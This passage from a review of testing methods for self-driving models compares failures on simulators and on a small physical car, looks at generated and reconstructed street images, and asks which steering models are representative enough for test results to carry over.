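In 642 test drives, image corruptions caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car than in the simulator, while adversarial images caused fewer. A simulator can therefore understate one risk and overstate another, so no single correction factor would fix both. Stocco and colleagues also found that they could use the models' uncertainty in the simulator to identify conditions that didn't need a physical test, which halved the number of physical tests.

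These results weaken the digital siblings study a little. Biagiola and colleagues justify using the twin by noting that its steering angles match those of the physical car. But the same research found that the twin's path and failures did not always match the car's, so a method that predicts the twin's failures well may predict the car's failures less accurately.

Results with adversarial images are most at risk from the reality gap, because the failures these images cause may be rare on a physical car. Those results include most of the retraining gain from the clustering metric PACE. Monitors that use uncertainty are also at risk, because a threshold chosen in a simulator could produce a very different number of false alarms on the road.

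A 1:16 scale car has little mass, and on an empty track it encounters no other drivers. The study shows that a reality gap exists even under these simple conditions with a carefully matched simulator, but it can't show how large the gap is for a full-size car in traffic.

### Generated images and reconstructed streets

Biagiola and colleagues also tested whether more realistic images help. On 25 roads in the digital twin, models using translated images completed 95 percent of drives on average, compared with 69 percent for models using ordinary simulated images. The translated images evidently kept what the models needed for steering. But the researchers chose the translation network by how good its images looked, and they describe a quantitative check as outside the study's scope. A network that occasionally removed a lane marking could cause failures unrelated to the driving model.

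More recent work uses diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, and models that combine images with text. In their 2025 survey of 91 studies, Song and colleagues list transforming existing scenes and reconstructing recorded ones among the main uses. They also report that these models generalise poorly to situations that are rare in their training data. This is a serious limitation for testing, because rare situations are often the ones testers most want to create.

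Results still depend on the simulator when its streets are reconstructed. Gao and colleagues' three simulators all use reconstructed streets, yet the same model could pass far more turns in one than in another. Different streets and pass rules may explain part of the difference, but some replays of human drives also failed, so some failures must come from the simulator or its rules.

According to Song and colleagues, EU rules on the approval of automated vehicles require manufacturers to validate any simulation tools they use. A fault detection study could reasonably do the equivalent by running a sample of both failing and safe scenarios on a physical car and reporting how many verdicts change. Testing only the failing scenarios would miss those that are safe in simulation but fail on the car.

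### Which driving models stand for the rest

Many studies still test steering models from 2016. Biagiola and colleagues list eleven earlier works that used Dave-2, Chauffeur or Epoch. Dave-2 comes from Nvidia and the other two from the Udacity competition. *DeepTest* used Chauffeur and Epoch in 2017, and Zhang and colleagues used versions of Dave-2 and Epoch in 2026.

Studies sometimes give the same name to different networks, which makes their results harder to compare. Stocco and colleagues describe a Chauffeur that stores features from the last 100 images. The Chauffeur in the digital siblings study has six image-processing layers and about 100,000 parameters, and its description mentions no memory. Epoch has 19 million parameters in one study and 26 million in another, although the larger one is described as a reduced version. If two studies of "Chauffeur" disagree, the difference may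 therefore come from the network rather than the testing method.

More recent systems have a much wider task.

| System | What it receives | What it controls | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | One camera image | Steering | Simulators and small cars |
| TransFuser++ | Camera, laser scanner (lidar) and speed | Steering, accelerator and brakes | CARLA |
| Autoware Mini | Lidar and a camera for traffic lights | The whole drive | CARLA and a Lexus in Tartu |
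| FrenetiX | A description of the traffic around the car | The planned path | BeamNG and a Volkswagen van in Munich |

Tests on a steering model can show whether a method finds badly handled bends, but not whether it finds late braking, a misread traffic light or a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre, because the model doesn't make those decisions. Some methods would also need much more computing power on a larger driving system. A modern computer can easily handle an ensemble of 50 copies of Dave-2, which has about 140 million parameters in total, but few cars could run 50 copies of a large driving system at once.

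Results for test selection metrics are probably the most sensitive to the choice of model. For example, most of neuron coverage's success on steering came from one model, Epoch. Testing several copies of each network, trained from different starting weights, would show how much of such a result comes from the network's design and how much from chance. Weiss and Tonella did this for small classifiers, and it is feasible for small steering models too.

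Evidence from industry is scarce. PRIMA, a 2021 method, ranks an input higher if small changes to the input or the model often change the prediction. Its developers tested it on four driving-scene recognition models at a large car company and reported that it worked there too. This is a better sign for practical use than another result on MNIST, and the surprise metric that Kim and colleagues tested with Hyundai offers similar support. Both experiments used perception models, though, so neither supports using these methods on a model that steers.
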